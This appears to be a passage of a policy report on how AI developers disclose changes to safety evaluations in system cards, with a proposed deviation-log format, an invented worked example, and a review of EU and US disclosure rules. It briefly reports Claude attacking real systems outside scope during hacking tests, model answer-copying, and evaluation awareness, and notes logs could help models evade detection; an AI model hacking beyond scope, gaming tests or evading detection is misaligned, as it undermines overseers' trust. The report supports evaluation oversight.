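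The UK institute's hacking test may be missing for reasons unrelated to Anthropic. Two days later, the institute had paused its riskiest hacking tests, which could explain the absence.

The alignment section shrank from 119 pages in June to 49 in September. The September list has no heading for outside testing by the UK institute or by Andon Labs, which each had one in June. Several honesty tests and a group of tests of how thoroughly the model investigates problems also lost their headings.

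When a heading is missing, Anthropic may have moved the results under a broader heading rather than dropped the test. For example, the June card has separate parts on measuring evaluation awareness and on suppressing it, while the September card has a general part on analysing the model's internal activity, which might cover some of the same topics. Anthropic also expects to publish some evidence on AI research outside system cards, including in its risk reports.

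Other tests, including at least seven of the general benchmarks, have a new version under a similar name. For example, Terminal-Bench went from version 2.1 to 4.0.

The September card also has new headings on whether the model attempts hacking outside its assigned scope, whether it copies answers, and the blind spots of Anthropic's main behavioural audit. The first is an obvious addition after Claude attacked real systems during hacking tests. But adding tests after seeing early results can bias a report as much as omitting them, and neither contents list shows when Anthropic chose its tests.

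Anthropic handled one removal especially well by announcing it in advance. In September it still reported the DNA-screening test but said it intended to drop the test from future cards, because it increasingly doubted that the results showed whether the designs would work biologically. The scores support this doubt. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one pathogen out of ten, while the much weaker Claude Sonnet 5 had met them for five, so the test probably doesn't measure what it was meant to measure.

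Anthropic's decision to drop the test is close to a proper amendment, because the company recorded the decision and its reason before testing the models it would affect. Readers of the next system card will know why the test is missing and that the decision didn't depend on the next model's score.

### What change logs record

A change log is most useful to people who have quoted an earlier version of the card. Developers use these logs to record changes to anything from spelling to safety conclusions.

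The log in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 contains one of the more important corrections, which concerns ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual reasoning puzzles. In the first version of the card, Anthropic said it had trained the model only on the public training puzzles. It had actually used a reshuffled mixture of the public training and test puzzles.

The first version also had a chart of scores on the public test puzzles. On 24 November 2025, Anthropic replaced those scores with results from a semi-private set of puzzles that it had not trained on. The correction matters because a high score proves little if the model has already trained on the test. The log is slightly confusing because Anthropic also writes there that all the reported numbers came from the semi-private set, which fits only the corrected chart. The log does not include an explanation of how the mistake happened.

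According to the same log, Anthropic added a section on another test, WebArena, after publication. The log includes no reason for the addition, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic had always planned to include the test, or whether it would have added a disappointing result.

Some corrections affect how a reader would repeat a test. In the card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic first described one test as having a limit of one million tokens, then corrected this to no limit. Anyone who repeated the test with the limit first reported might have got a lower score. The log gives both the old and new wording.

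Giving both wordings also lets readers check the correction. In the Claude Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic corrected its description of a commitment to publish sabotage risk reports. It had written that the commitment covered "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5, and it narrowed this to "all future frontier models" to match the Opus 4.5 card. But the commitment in the Opus 4.5 card applies to frontier models that "clearly exceed" Opus 4.5, so the corrected description is still slightly broader than the original.

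Other entries are less informative. The day after publishing its card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic corrected the findings of an outside group, Eleos AI Research, to match the latest version of the group's report. The log doesn't include the earlier findings or indicate whether the new ones were more worrying, so a reader would need both copies of the card to find out. Another entry from the same day clearly describes a simple error. Anthropic removed a quotation that it had attributed to Claude Mythos Preview but that came from Claude Opus 4.6.

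### When the product changes after release

The log for Claude Fable 5 records a change to the product as well as the document. Anthropic released the model with new safeguards against using it to develop competing frontier AI models. Two days later, Anthropic changed the safeguards so that flagged requests would go to one of its Opus models instead, and updated the descriptions of them throughout the card.

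Anthropic also deleted a footnote about the alignment of models with the original safeguards as "no longer relevant", though it was still relevant to anyone who had used Fable 5 in those two days. Anthropic kept its discussion of the original safeguards in the model welfare section and labelled it as describing the earlier version, which would have been a good way to treat the footnote too.

The log doesn't mention any new tests of the revised safeguards. The June card includes alignment investigations run with Fable 5's safeguards on, and readers can't tell from the log whether those results would be the same after the change. The change may well not have affected most of them, because these safeguards apply to a narrow set of requests.

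This situation is likely to recur. Anthropic says its protection against attempts to bypass Claude Opus 5.5's cyber safeguards is temporarily stricter than the company would like, while it works to reduce the number of harmless requests the safeguards block. Loosening this protection would make the published refusal results out of date, even though Anthropic had planned and announced the change, so readers would need a dated entry and, ideally, new results.

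OpenAI also updates its cards when it makes models available in new ways. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that on 24 April 2026 OpenAI added information to its GPT-5.5 card about safeguards for customers who build the model into their own software. The update covered a new product and did not correct the existing card.

### What change logs miss

Anthropic made another correction to the Fable 5 card on 25 June. The executive summary had rated the risk from misalignment as "low", while the body of the card rated it "very low", and Anthropic changed the summary to match. Anthropic treats the two ratings as different. In the September card, it says it raised its rating from "very low" to "low" after recent incidents. Someone who had read only the original June summary would think the rating had stayed the same.

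The log lists this correction alongside a hyperlink fix. An earlier set of entries lists the changed safeguards below a note that Anthropic had switched to American spelling. It would take little extra work to mark the entries that affect a result or conclusion, as the FDA recommends for important deviations in clinical trials.

The closest thing to a disclosed deviation is an entry about BenchCAD, a test in the card's section on visual tasks. The card first described a grading change that Anthropic had not yet made when it ran the model, and Anthropic later corrected the description to match the grading it had used. The entry shows that the published runs differed from what the testers intended, but Anthropic logged it only because the first description was wrong. If the card had correctly described the old grading from the start, readers would not have known that a change was under way.

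The log also omits most changes made during testing. If a team completes fewer runs than it planned but reports the score correctly, the log will stay empty. Conversely, a card with a long log may describe an evaluation that followed its plan exactly, if the entries only correct errors in the card's text. The number of entries is therefore a poor measure of how much an evaluation changed.

The September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has no change log, most likely because Anthropic had not yet edited it. A line saying "no changes since publication" would let readers distinguish an unedited card from one that was edited without notice.

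### Scoring cards against a standard

The most systematic comparison of what developers report is *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025). It scored the spring 2025 cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks.

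Two of the researchers independently judged whether each card satisfied, partly satisfied or failed each criterion for each test. All three then met to settle disagreements, deciding a few by majority vote. Before finalising the results, they sent them to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections. They disclosed that, because of time constraints, only one researcher instead of two initially assessed Google's card, though all three reviewed it later.

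Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly satisfied somewhere in the three cards, eight of them fully. Reporting on individual tests was much worse. OpenAI at least partly satisfied 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, the laboratory troubleshooting test, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long biology questions. The best result for any test was 11 of 23 in Anthropic's card and 5 of 19 in Google's. The developers could therefore have improved their reporting considerably by adopting one another's practices.

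None of the cards met the other seven criteria. Reed and colleagues single out three gaps:

- No card included an example question from a test.
- No card fully described how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities.
- No card set out concretely which results would have led to a different conclusion.

The last gap makes changes hardest to judge, because readers can't tell whether a dropped test or a new metric could have affected the risk rating.

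The study also includes an example of how the choice of question format can hide progress. In its o3 card, OpenAI used a version of the virology questions with one correct answer each, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models on the harder version, in which a model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

OpenAI did not depart from SecureBio's recommended method, because SecureBio published it after the card came out. But a reader of the card could reasonably have concluded that o3 knew no more virology than its predecessor, and the harder test contradicts that conclusion. OpenAI reported ProtocolQA much better, clearly explaining its change of format.

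The sample was only three cards, which Reed and colleagues chose for their relatively detailed reporting. They excluded some companies that had published too little to compare, so the average developer's reporting was probably worse. They had also helped to write STREAM. It came out after all three cards, so the scores measure how far the cards were from a standard the developers had not yet seen, not whether the developers had broken any rule.

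STREAM only partly covers changes. A developer could earn a high score by describing its test questions, graders and human comparisons perfectly, even if it left out a whole model snapshot or test. Someone checking for deviations would need a separate set of questions.

### Newer assessments

The September Claude card has mixed results on the three weakest points. Anthropic describes the conditions of one biological design test in useful detail, including the hardware, a two-million-token limit, the lack of internet access and eight attempts per model in each condition. The card's section on the virology questions has no example question.

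Anthropic now states part of what would change its assessment of models' ability to do AI research. In its internal test, CoBench, a model tries to find the causes of real problems that the company's engineers solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%. A lower score is therefore evidence that a model has not reached this level, but a higher score would not prove that it has. Anthropic says it has added problems to CoBench since its August risk report, so the new scores are not directly comparable with those in the report.

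The biological threshold is less clear. Expert red-teamers rated how much Mythos 5.1 had helped them on a scale from 0 to 4, with 4 meaning help comparable to a world-leading expert. None gave it a 4. Anthropic reported that its three chemistry experts disagreed. Two rated the model as highly as its predecessor, and the third gave it 0. But Anthropic doesn't say how many experts would have to give a 4, or in which fields, for it to conclude that the model had crossed the threshold for novel weapons.

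The problem continued in the next card. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that the new model had not crossed this threshold, but asked "what kind of higher number would have triggered" it. In one exercise, graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the participants' work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. However, no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and readers do not know which of these two measures matters more to Anthropic.

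When a system card states the condition behind a conclusion, readers can challenge that conclusion more easily. Anthropic's September cards say the company looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress caused by AI. Mowshowitz could therefore challenge its conclusion about Mythos 5.2 by citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as three, although the two figures may not measure the same thing.

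Mowshowitz's reviews are one person's opinions and don't use a fixed scoring system, so they can't show whether cards are improving. Mowshowitz also considers length, and in *GPT 5.5* called OpenAI's card "stingy" compared with Anthropic's recent ones. Longer cards have room for more evidence, but length is a poor guide to how well a developer reports changes. In its later GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI gave part of its reason for retiring two biological tests and published their final scores.

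The developers do not appear to have replied publicly to the complaint in *PREP-Eval* about tests they may have run but left out of their 2025 cards. Anthropic's September card partly addresses the complaint by naming a hacking test that Anthropic retired and research tasks that it did not run. But the card does not list every test that Anthropic ran on the model, so readers still can't tell whether any results are missing.

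## A log of changes for AI evaluations, with a worked example

Developers already disclose many changes in their system cards, but they are scattered through footnotes, test descriptions and change logs, so readers have to find each one and work out how it affected the result. A deviation log would list each departure from the evaluation plan in one place. Testers should fill it in as they work, because a month later few will remember which scores they had seen when they replaced a grader.

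### The fields of an entry

| Field | What to write | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | The model version, tasks, grader, sample size or threshold in the plan | Trials |
| Done | The same details, as carried out | Trials |
| Date | The day of the decision | Trials |
| Who decided | The roles of the people who proposed and approved the change | Trials |
| Reason | What prompted the change | Trials |
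| Results seen | Which results those people knew at the time | Trials |
| Expected direction | Whether the change makes the model look more or less dangerous | Mostly AI testing |
| Check | Any rerun, regrading or comparison of the old and new methods | Mostly AI testing |
| Effect on the conclusion | Whether the safety conclusion stands, weakens or changes | Adapted from trials |

CONSORT and CONSERVE, two checklists for clinical trials, cover the first six fields. CONSERVE also covers the impact of a change, but an AI log needs a separate field for direction because a higher score can be worrying or reassuring. The field for checks is more useful than it would be in medicine because AI tests are usually easier to rerun.

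Entries should give numbers wherever possible. *When the harness decides success* (2026), an AI paper with a table of its deviations, reports that one part of the study was capped at 200 templates instead of the 290 the registered rule would have set. If the templates are independent and count equally, readers can work out that the cap widened the margin of error by about 20%. They could not have worked this out from an entry that read only "We used fewer templates."

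The field that records who decided on a change can be short. *Innovative population-based strategies for primary prevention of cardiovascular disease*, a report on a two-year trial that the pandemic disrupted, lists the groups in order. Local organisers and officials discussed the changes with the research team, the international team debated them, and the national ethics committee then received them. In an AI company, readers mainly need to know whether the testers or someone responsible for the launch made the decision.

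"Results seen" needs more than a yes or no. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (Xu and Chen, 2026) reports four studies of the prompts, token limits and other software around a language model. Its table of deviations has a column headed "Seen", with entries such as "counts only" and "all aggregates". This detail matters because someone who knows every average has far more opportunity to favour a result than someone who knows only how many runs have finished.

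This field is needed even when a change is recorded before the runs it affects. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), a study of AI agents that use tools, lists amendments separately from deviations. The researchers fixed every amendment before the runs it governed, but they added one after an earlier prediction had failed. They disclose this, so readers can treat the amendment as a response to a result.

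The testers should fill in the expected direction before they run any check. Otherwise they may see the new score and decide that they had expected it.

### Deciding whether a change is material

A log that gives a late signature the same prominence as a missing test will hide the missing test. A deviation is material if the answer to any of these questions is yes:

- Could it move the result across a threshold?
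- Could it alter a comparison, such as which of two models is more capable?
- Could it widen the uncertainty enough to affect the conclusion?

CONSERVE has a broader test. Reid and colleagues explain that it applies to changes that could meaningfully affect a trial's research question, ethics, validity, feasibility or statistical power. A narrower test suits a safety evaluation because the evaluation's main purpose is to support a decision about safeguards.

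Xu and Chen report a trivial change. After a restart, their cloud provider assigned them a different graphics processor of the same model. They reran a set of pilot questions, and the outputs matched the old ones token for token. The change could not plausibly affect a threshold, a comparison or the uncertainty, so one line in an appendix is enough.

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* contains a borderline case. The researchers planned an additional experiment with three arms but did not run the arm that stated the cost of each tool call. Their predictions concerned only the other two arms, so the omission could not change whether those predictions held. But it would matter for any claim about whether stating the cost changes an agent's behaviour.

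A new rule for scoring refusals on OpenAI's test of tacit laboratory knowledge would be a serious change, because the choice of rule determines whether GPT-6 Astra scores above or below the alarm level. A team that planned to count refusals as successes but then counted them as failures would turn an alarming result into a reassuring one. It should publish both scores, even if it had an excellent reason for switching.

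Teams should also apply the test to all their changes together. If a model scores two points below an alarm level, three changes that each lowered its score by one point are material together, although none is material alone. When a team cannot tell whether a change matters, it should treat the change as material until a check shows otherwise.

### Two papers that publish their deviations

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 academic papers that evaluate language models. They found that the typical paper tests a model well behind the best one available at the time. They estimated that 52.5% of the papers' abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general instead of about the particular models tested.

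Gringras and Salahshoor had planned to use GPT-5.4 mini to extract information from the papers, but switched to a DeepSeek model that cost about 7% as much per token. They tested the effect on 150 papers by comparing two panels of three AI models, one with the planned model and one with its replacement. The panels' agreement rates on a paper's main model were 79.0% and 79.2%, so the switch seems to have done little harm to identifying the main model. The plan called for a halt if agreement fell below 80%, and they disclose that they did not enforce this. Agreement was 85.1% under the rule they used to choose the main model for their analysis.

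Gringras and Salahshoor missed another stopping point because an early figure was misleading. Two people had labelled a sample of papers, and the plan required their agreement on the main model to reach 0.80 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The first calculation gave 0.896, so work continued, but the final figure was 0.681. They revised their coding scheme but did not have two people validate it again, and they acknowledge that they should have done so before the main extraction.

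The most useful part of their statement concerns the headline figure. The plan called for an independent third reviewer to settle disagreements between the two human coders, but an AI model settled them under the direction of one of the coders. The estimate was 52.5%, but it would be 50.2% using only one coder's labels and 58.6% using only the other's. Readers can therefore safely describe the result as "about half", but not as "a clear majority".

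The statement is weaker on timing and on missing analyses. It does not date the decisions and rarely shows which results the researchers had seen when they made them. It lists several registered analyses as "not reported". Gringras and Salahshoor say in the statement that they never ran one of these, and elsewhere in the paper that they did not complete another, a planned set of alternative calculations. But it is unclear from the statement whether they calculated a third, which would have broken down the elicitation shortfall by field.

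They keep smaller deviations in a time-stamped register, available only on request. They judge that these deviations do not meaningfully affect the findings, and they may be right, but readers should be able to check this without having to ask.

Xu and Chen publish far more, listing 30 exceptions, known deviations and later additions to the plan for their first study alone. In a separate table, they explain what happened in the more important cases, how it bears on the results and what they had seen at the time.

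In one entry, Xu and Chen describe waiving a stopping rule. They had planted faults in their test software to see whether repeating an experiment would reveal them. An automatic check was supposed to halt a run if a model kept reasoning after the testers had switched its reasoning off. One of the planted faults set off the check, a case their plan did not cover. They let the check record failures without halting that stage, set the partial run aside and started again.

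The evidence supports their decision. The new run reproduced all 3,700 calls from the failed attempt exactly. The check failed on 324 of 1,204 relevant calls with the fault present and on none of 11,265 calls in the clean stages. The log entries date from 1 and 2 October 2026, when Xu and Chen had seen only counts.

Their fourth study shows the problem with having no materiality test. They had promised to commit hashes of every request before a certain stage, so that others could later verify that the requests had not changed. They saved each request before sending it but did not commit the hashes in time. They disclosed this beforehand without calling it a deviation. After they had read the results, a review by the AI tool Codex concluded that it was a deviation under their own rules, and under those rules any deviation made every result descriptive only.

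Xu and Chen accepted this and reran the analysis. All 8,426 numbers stayed the same, but five of the study's 12 claims were no longer labeled as having met their criteria. This strict rule stops researchers from excusing their own lapses, but it gives a late hash the same consequence as a replaced metric. A developer under this rule would have a strong reason not to call anything a deviation.

Outsiders can verify what Xu and Chen's first three plans contained but not when they became final, because those times appear only in a private repository. Their table of deviations "that bear on a result" also includes several entries that they mark as having no bearing, which makes the important ones harder to find.

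### An invented evaluation, from plan to log

The developer, model and numbers in this example are invented. The developer plans to test an early, a middle and a final snapshot of a model on 200 open-ended questions about laboratory problems. An AI grader will mark the answers, and the developer will report the highest score. The alarm level is 50%.

The developer also plans a study in which 200 novices try to plan a harmless laboratory procedure, half of them with the model's help. The alarm level for this study is a 25-point improvement. If both results are below their alarm levels, the developer will conclude that the model is below the threshold for stronger safeguards.

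The team departs from the plan three times:

| Field | Dropped snapshot | Replaced grader | Smaller human study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | Early, middle and final snapshots | Grader A | 100 people per group |
| Done | Early and final snapshots | Grader B | 50 people per group |
| Date | 14 April | 22 April | 24 April |
| Who decided | Product lead | Evaluation lead | Finance director and evaluation lead |
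| Reason | Launch testing needed the servers | Grader A accepted vague answers | To save $120,000 |
| Results seen | Early snapshot: 45% | Early snapshot: 45%; final snapshot: 51.5% | All question scores; nothing from the study |
| Expected direction | Less dangerous, or no change | Less dangerous | No fixed direction, but more uncertainty |
| Check | None, though the snapshot still exists | Both graders marked every answer; experts reviewed disagreements | Compared the margins of error for both sizes |
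| Effect on the conclusion | The highest score may be too low | The score is closer to the alarm level than Grader B suggests | The study cannot rule out an alarming improvement |

Replacing the grader looks the most suspicious because the team did it after seeing a score above the alarm level. Grader A had accepted 103 of the final snapshot's 200 answers, and Grader B accepted 93, which lowered the score from 51.5% to 46.5%. The graders disagreed on 18 answers, of which Grader A accepted 14 and Grader B accepted four.

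Two virologists reviewed the 18 answers without knowing how either grader had marked them. They accepted five of the 14 and three of the four. Adding these to the 89 answers that both graders had accepted gives

(89 + 5 + 3) / 200 = 48.5%.

The experts sided with Grader B on 12 of the 18 answers, so the team had a good reason to replace Grader A, but the new grader was slightly too strict. The corrected score also depends on the assumption that the graders were right whenever they agreed. The experts could test this by marking a random sample of the answers on which the graders agreed.

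The dropped middle snapshot matters because the corrected score is so close to 50%. If the middle snapshot's true score is also 48.5% and its errors are independent of the final snapshot's, it has a little over a one-in-three chance of scoring at least 50%. The developer still has the snapshot, so testing it would be better than debating its likely score.

In the human study, 15 of 50 people succeed without the model and 20 of 50 succeed with it, an improvement of ten percentage points. The 95% interval runs from −9 to 29 points, so it includes the alarm level. With 100 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would have run from −3 to 23 points and excluded the alarm level.

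| | Before disclosure | After disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 46.5%, below the alarm level of 50% | 48.5% after expert review, or 51.5% with the planned grader; one of three snapshots untested |
| Human study | Ten-point improvement, below the alarm level of 25 | Ten-point improvement, with an interval from −9 to 29 |
| Conclusion | The model is below the threshold | The evidence does not show that the model is below the threshold |

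Every number in the first column is accurate, the team had an understandable reason for each change, and the disclosures do not show that the model is dangerous. The developer could test the middle snapshot and recruit the other 100 people, or apply the stronger safeguards as a precaution. If it recruits more people after seeing the first results, it should log that decision too and adjust the analysis for the early look at the data.

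The log should also show how many people took part under each set of conditions. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of how people oversee AI, reports a plan to recruit 70 participants in one wave and 36 in another. Only 67 completed the first wave, so the researchers recruited 39 for the second and reached the planned total of 106. They also changed the incentives for the second wave, and they declare that change as a deviation. Comparing only the planned and actual totals would not reveal either change.

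### Where to put the log

The summary of material deviations belongs beside the headline result, because most readers will stop there. The invented developer could write: "We tested two of three planned snapshots. We replaced the grader after seeing the scores; the planned grader gives 51.5%. The human study was half its planned size." Xu and Chen do more than most by mentioning the late hashes and their consequence in their abstract. Gringras and Salahshoor's abstract gives the 52.5% estimate but omits the alternatives of 50.2% and 58.6%.

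The full log can go in an appendix that includes trivial changes and marks material ones. Each entry should have a permanent number so that the summary and any later correction can refer to it. If there were no deviations, the developer should say so, since a missing log could also mean that nobody kept one. A short results card can link to the log, as Ghosh and colleagues suggest for decisions made during testing.

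Some entries will contain details that could help an attacker. Suppose a team removes a task because the model found a way past DNA screening that the grader could not assess. The public entry could omit the method but give the date, the general reason, the results the team had seen and the effect on the score. A trusted reader, such as an expert at a government AI institute, would receive the full entry. That reader could publish the number of entries with withheld details and say whether the developer had judged their importance fairly.

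An entry should stay in the count and the summary even if some of its details are withheld. From a sentence like "One change, whose details we have withheld, probably lowered the score by up to three points", readers can judge how cautious to be, and an attacker learns very little. If even the direction of the effect would reveal a weakness, the trusted reader could confirm whether the safety conclusion still holds.

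Xu and Chen had to protect benchmark questions, which lose their value once public but are not dangerous. They published their lists of additions to the plan but removed the codes that identify individual questions. This approach would also work for hazardous tasks.

Earlier versions of their paper printed prompts in full, including passages resembling benchmark questions that they now withhold. They also uploaded lists of hashes by mistake, and the answers to seven questions could be recovered from them. A developer that publishes hashes of withheld log entries should therefore add a random number to each entry before hashing it, as it would for a hashed plan, and have the trusted reader check the public version before release.

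## Whether disclosure of changes should be required

The EU's Code of Practice and the AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois all require developers to report on their tests, but none requires them to publish a list of what changed during testing. Whether they should require one depends on how much the list would help readers and how much it would burden the people who write it.

### What the rules require now

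The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers general-purpose AI, and its safety chapter applies to models that pose "systemic risk". Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show another way that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The Commission was due to begin enforcing the Act's rules for these models on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

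Under the Code, a developer gives the Commission's AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report must include "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks", along with the scoring and elicitation methods and a comparison across model versions. A developer that dislikes a snapshot's score therefore can't leave the score out if it is relevant.

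If a developer never runs a planned test, it has no result to report. The Code requires the developer to keep track of "key decisions" in its risk assessment and show them to the AI Office on request. That would probably cover cancelling a large human study, but perhaps not replacing a grader. The Code also requires dated changelogs, but only for updates to the Model Report and the developer's safety framework. Developers must justify departures from the Code's list of security measures, but the Code has no similar rule for departures from an evaluation plan.

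The public sees much less than the AI Office does. Developers publish only a summary, when one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive details from it.

California's SB 53 relies mainly on publication. According to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results when they release a new model. They do not have to list every test, name the ones they cancelled or explain a new metric. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith.

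Suppose a developer tests three snapshots and one exceeds the alarm level. If the developer writes that "every version we tested was below the alarm level", it has probably broken the law. If it instead writes that "two versions were below the alarm level", the sentence is true, and the state would have to argue that omitting the third made it misleading.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires the same summaries. Earlier drafts also required outside audits, but legislators dropped that requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

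From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor each year and give it access to all the material it reasonably needs. The auditor's report must describe and explain any "material deviations" from the law's requirements for safety frameworks and reports, not from the evaluation plan. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

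| Rule | Result of a test the developer ran | Planned test it never ran | Changed metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Disclosed privately, if relevant to a systemic risk | Merely recorded, if dropping it was a key decision | Final method disclosed privately; the change merely recorded, if a key decision |
| California | Published in summary, with no duty to cover every test | None of these | None of these |
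| New York | Published in summary, with no duty to cover every test | None of these | None of these |
| Illinois | Published in summary, with no duty to cover every test | None of these, unless it breaks the law's requirements; then published in the audit report | None of these, unless it breaks the law's requirements; then published in the audit report |

The state laws are stricter about changes to a developer's safety framework. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This requirement would cover many changes to a threshold. The developer must also comply with its framework, so skipping a test that the framework requires is a violation. But few frameworks specify tests in that much detail.

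### The argument for a requirement

The case for requiring disclosure has four premises:

1. Evaluators have choices to make during testing and an interest in the result.
2. Hidden choices make the result weaker evidence.
3. Disclosure lets readers correct for those choices.
4. The benefit of disclosure exceeds its cost.

These premises support disclosure, but they justify a legal requirement only if developers will not disclose enough voluntarily. A company might keep an excellent log without any law, and a requirement would then add only paperwork.

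### Should testers be free to adapt?

Evaluators clearly have choices, but their interest in the result is mixed. An alarming score can delay a launch, but a developer that misses a danger may face a disaster later, and many safety staff took their jobs to find problems. Outside evaluators have no product to sell, though some depend on developers for access.

These motives can conflict without cancelling out. Staff who want to find dangers may still be more likely to look for a fault in the grader when the score is alarming than when it is reassuring, so the premise can hold even if everyone is honest.

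A better objection is that safety testing is exploratory and should adapt. A tester who notices a model doing something strange ought to follow it up, even if the plan doesn't call for it. If every change meant an awkward public disclosure, testers might stick to the plan even when changing it would improve the test.

Vaccaro, who argues for pre-registering experiments with AI agents, answers a similar objection. Pre-registration allows exploration, but researchers have to label it as exploration. They can also register rules for adapting the experiment, and changes made under those rules are not deviations. In one of Vaccaro's examples, the researchers give the model 500 more tokens of context if a pilot shows accuracy below 20%, and switch to harder questions from a backup set if accuracy is above 90%.

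In safety testing, the need for disclosure also depends on what the tester found. If a tester abandons the plan and gets a model to give working instructions for a weapon, the plan hardly matters, because one success proves that the model can do it. But the strength of a claim that nobody could get the model to help depends on how many people tried, for how long, with which tools and on which versions. A requirement could therefore be light for alarming findings and stricter for reassuring ones, which would leave testers free to investigate anything that looks dangerous.

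### Does a hidden choice weaken the evidence?

A sceptic could reply that the testers' plans did not affect the model's answers, so if the published score is accurate, it should not matter that they considered other metrics.

Disclosure matters because readers learn about the model from a result that the team selected. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and each metric gives a reassuring result for 90% of safe models and 10% of dangerous ones. If a team reports the one metric it had planned and the result is reassuring, the chance that the model is safe rises from 50% to 90%.

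Now suppose the team calculates five independent metrics and reports only the most reassuring one. A safe model will almost always have at least one reassuring result, but so will 41% of dangerous models. Given the same published number, the chance that the model is safe is now only 71%.

| What readers know about a reassuring result | Chance that the model is safe |
|---|---|
| The team reported the metric it had planned | 90% |
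| The team picked the most reassuring of five | 71% |
| The team was equally likely to have done either | 79% |

In the last row, a careful team that followed its plan has evidence that justifies 90% confidence in its result, but readers who cannot tell it from a careless team should have only 79% confidence. This gap would usually be smaller for metrics calculated from the same runs. Disclosure helps the careful team get credit for its work, so good evaluators have a reason to want a common rule.

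Replication results in psychology suggest that undisclosed research choices can make published findings less reliable. Vaccaro cites a large 2015 replication project in which 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results but only 36% of the replications did. The replicated effects were about half the original size. Undisclosed choices were probably only part of the cause, since small samples and journals' preference for positive results can also produce this pattern.

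Researchers disagree about whether cheap experiments need pre-registration. Horton and colleagues, in a 2023 paper that Vaccaro quotes, say it suits traditional experiments, whose high cost discourages researchers from trying many versions and picking one. They see little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro draws the opposite conclusion, because researchers can try hundreds of versions and publish one when each attempt costs almost nothing. She points out that systematic reviews of existing studies are also cheap to redo, yet researchers now widely endorse registering them.

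Another objection is that AI researchers can release their code, so anyone who doubts a result can easily rerun the experiment. Vaccaro replies that released code lets others repeat the published analysis but does not reveal the analyses the team abandoned. It also wrongly puts the burden on reviewers, who would have to search for alternatives the original team already knows.

Rerunning an evaluation is a better safeguard for a public benchmark on a released model, because outsiders can repeat the test and the benchmark determines most of the choices in advance. Rerunning offers little protection for a secret biological test on a helpful-only snapshot, because almost nobody outside the company can repeat it.

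### Can readers correct for what they cannot rerun?

The third premise is the weakest as stated. If a developer discloses that it replaced a grader and gives both scores, readers can choose between them. If it discloses that it excluded ten crashed runs, they can calculate the highest and lowest possible scores. But if it discloses that it cancelled a test of novices, they cannot work out how the novices would have performed.

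When a developer discloses deviations without explaining their effects, readers can only trust the conclusion less, and they may not know how much less. They may also overreact, for example by assuming that an evaluation with 40 logged deviations was badly run even if 38 of them are trivial. Disclosure helps readers more reliably when the developer marks the material deviations and states the likely direction of each one's effect.

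An auditor or regulator with more access can do better. Under the European Commission's Code, a Model Report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples are often too few to reveal a problem. If a grader marks one answer in ten wrongly, a random sample of five contains no wrong mark 59% of the time. With 50 samples, that happens about 0.5% of the time. If a log showed that the developer had changed the grader, an official would know which evaluation to request more samples from.

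This suggests a more modest third premise, that disclosure lets some readers correct the result and helps the rest see when to be cautious. This premise is enough to support disclosure to an expert with access, but it gives weaker support for publishing every entry, since most of the public could do little with the full log.

Disclosure also does not stop a launch by itself. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, argues that "mere transparency is insufficient". A developer could publish a perfect log, admit that its tests could not rule out a dangerous capability, and release the model anyway. The benefit of disclosure depends on customers, journalists, regulators or the developer's own board acting on what they read.

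### What would it cost?

**Hazards and leaks.** A public log could reveal a way past a safeguard or put details of a test into future models' training data. Withholding the tasks prevents much of this, but an entry explaining how testers spotted cheating could still help a later model recognise the test or avoid detection. Test writers sometimes put a unique marker, called a canary string, in their files so that developers can remove those files from training data. The Code mentions respecting these markers as one way to keep test data out of training, but they work only if every developer filters for them. Sensitive entries should therefore go to a trusted reader, with only an outline made public.

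**Time.** Some new models come out only weeks after the previous one. The European Commission's Code gives 20 business days, or four weeks, as an example of enough time for most evaluations. Some of Anthropic's recent system cards came out less than four weeks apart, though a company can test two models at once.

Writing the log need not take long. Xu and Chen listed 30 exceptions, deviations and additions for one of their studies. At 20 minutes each, a list that long would take ten hours to write, and the staff who made the decisions already know most of what it should say. Reconstructing that information later, or having lawyers approve every sentence, would take longer.

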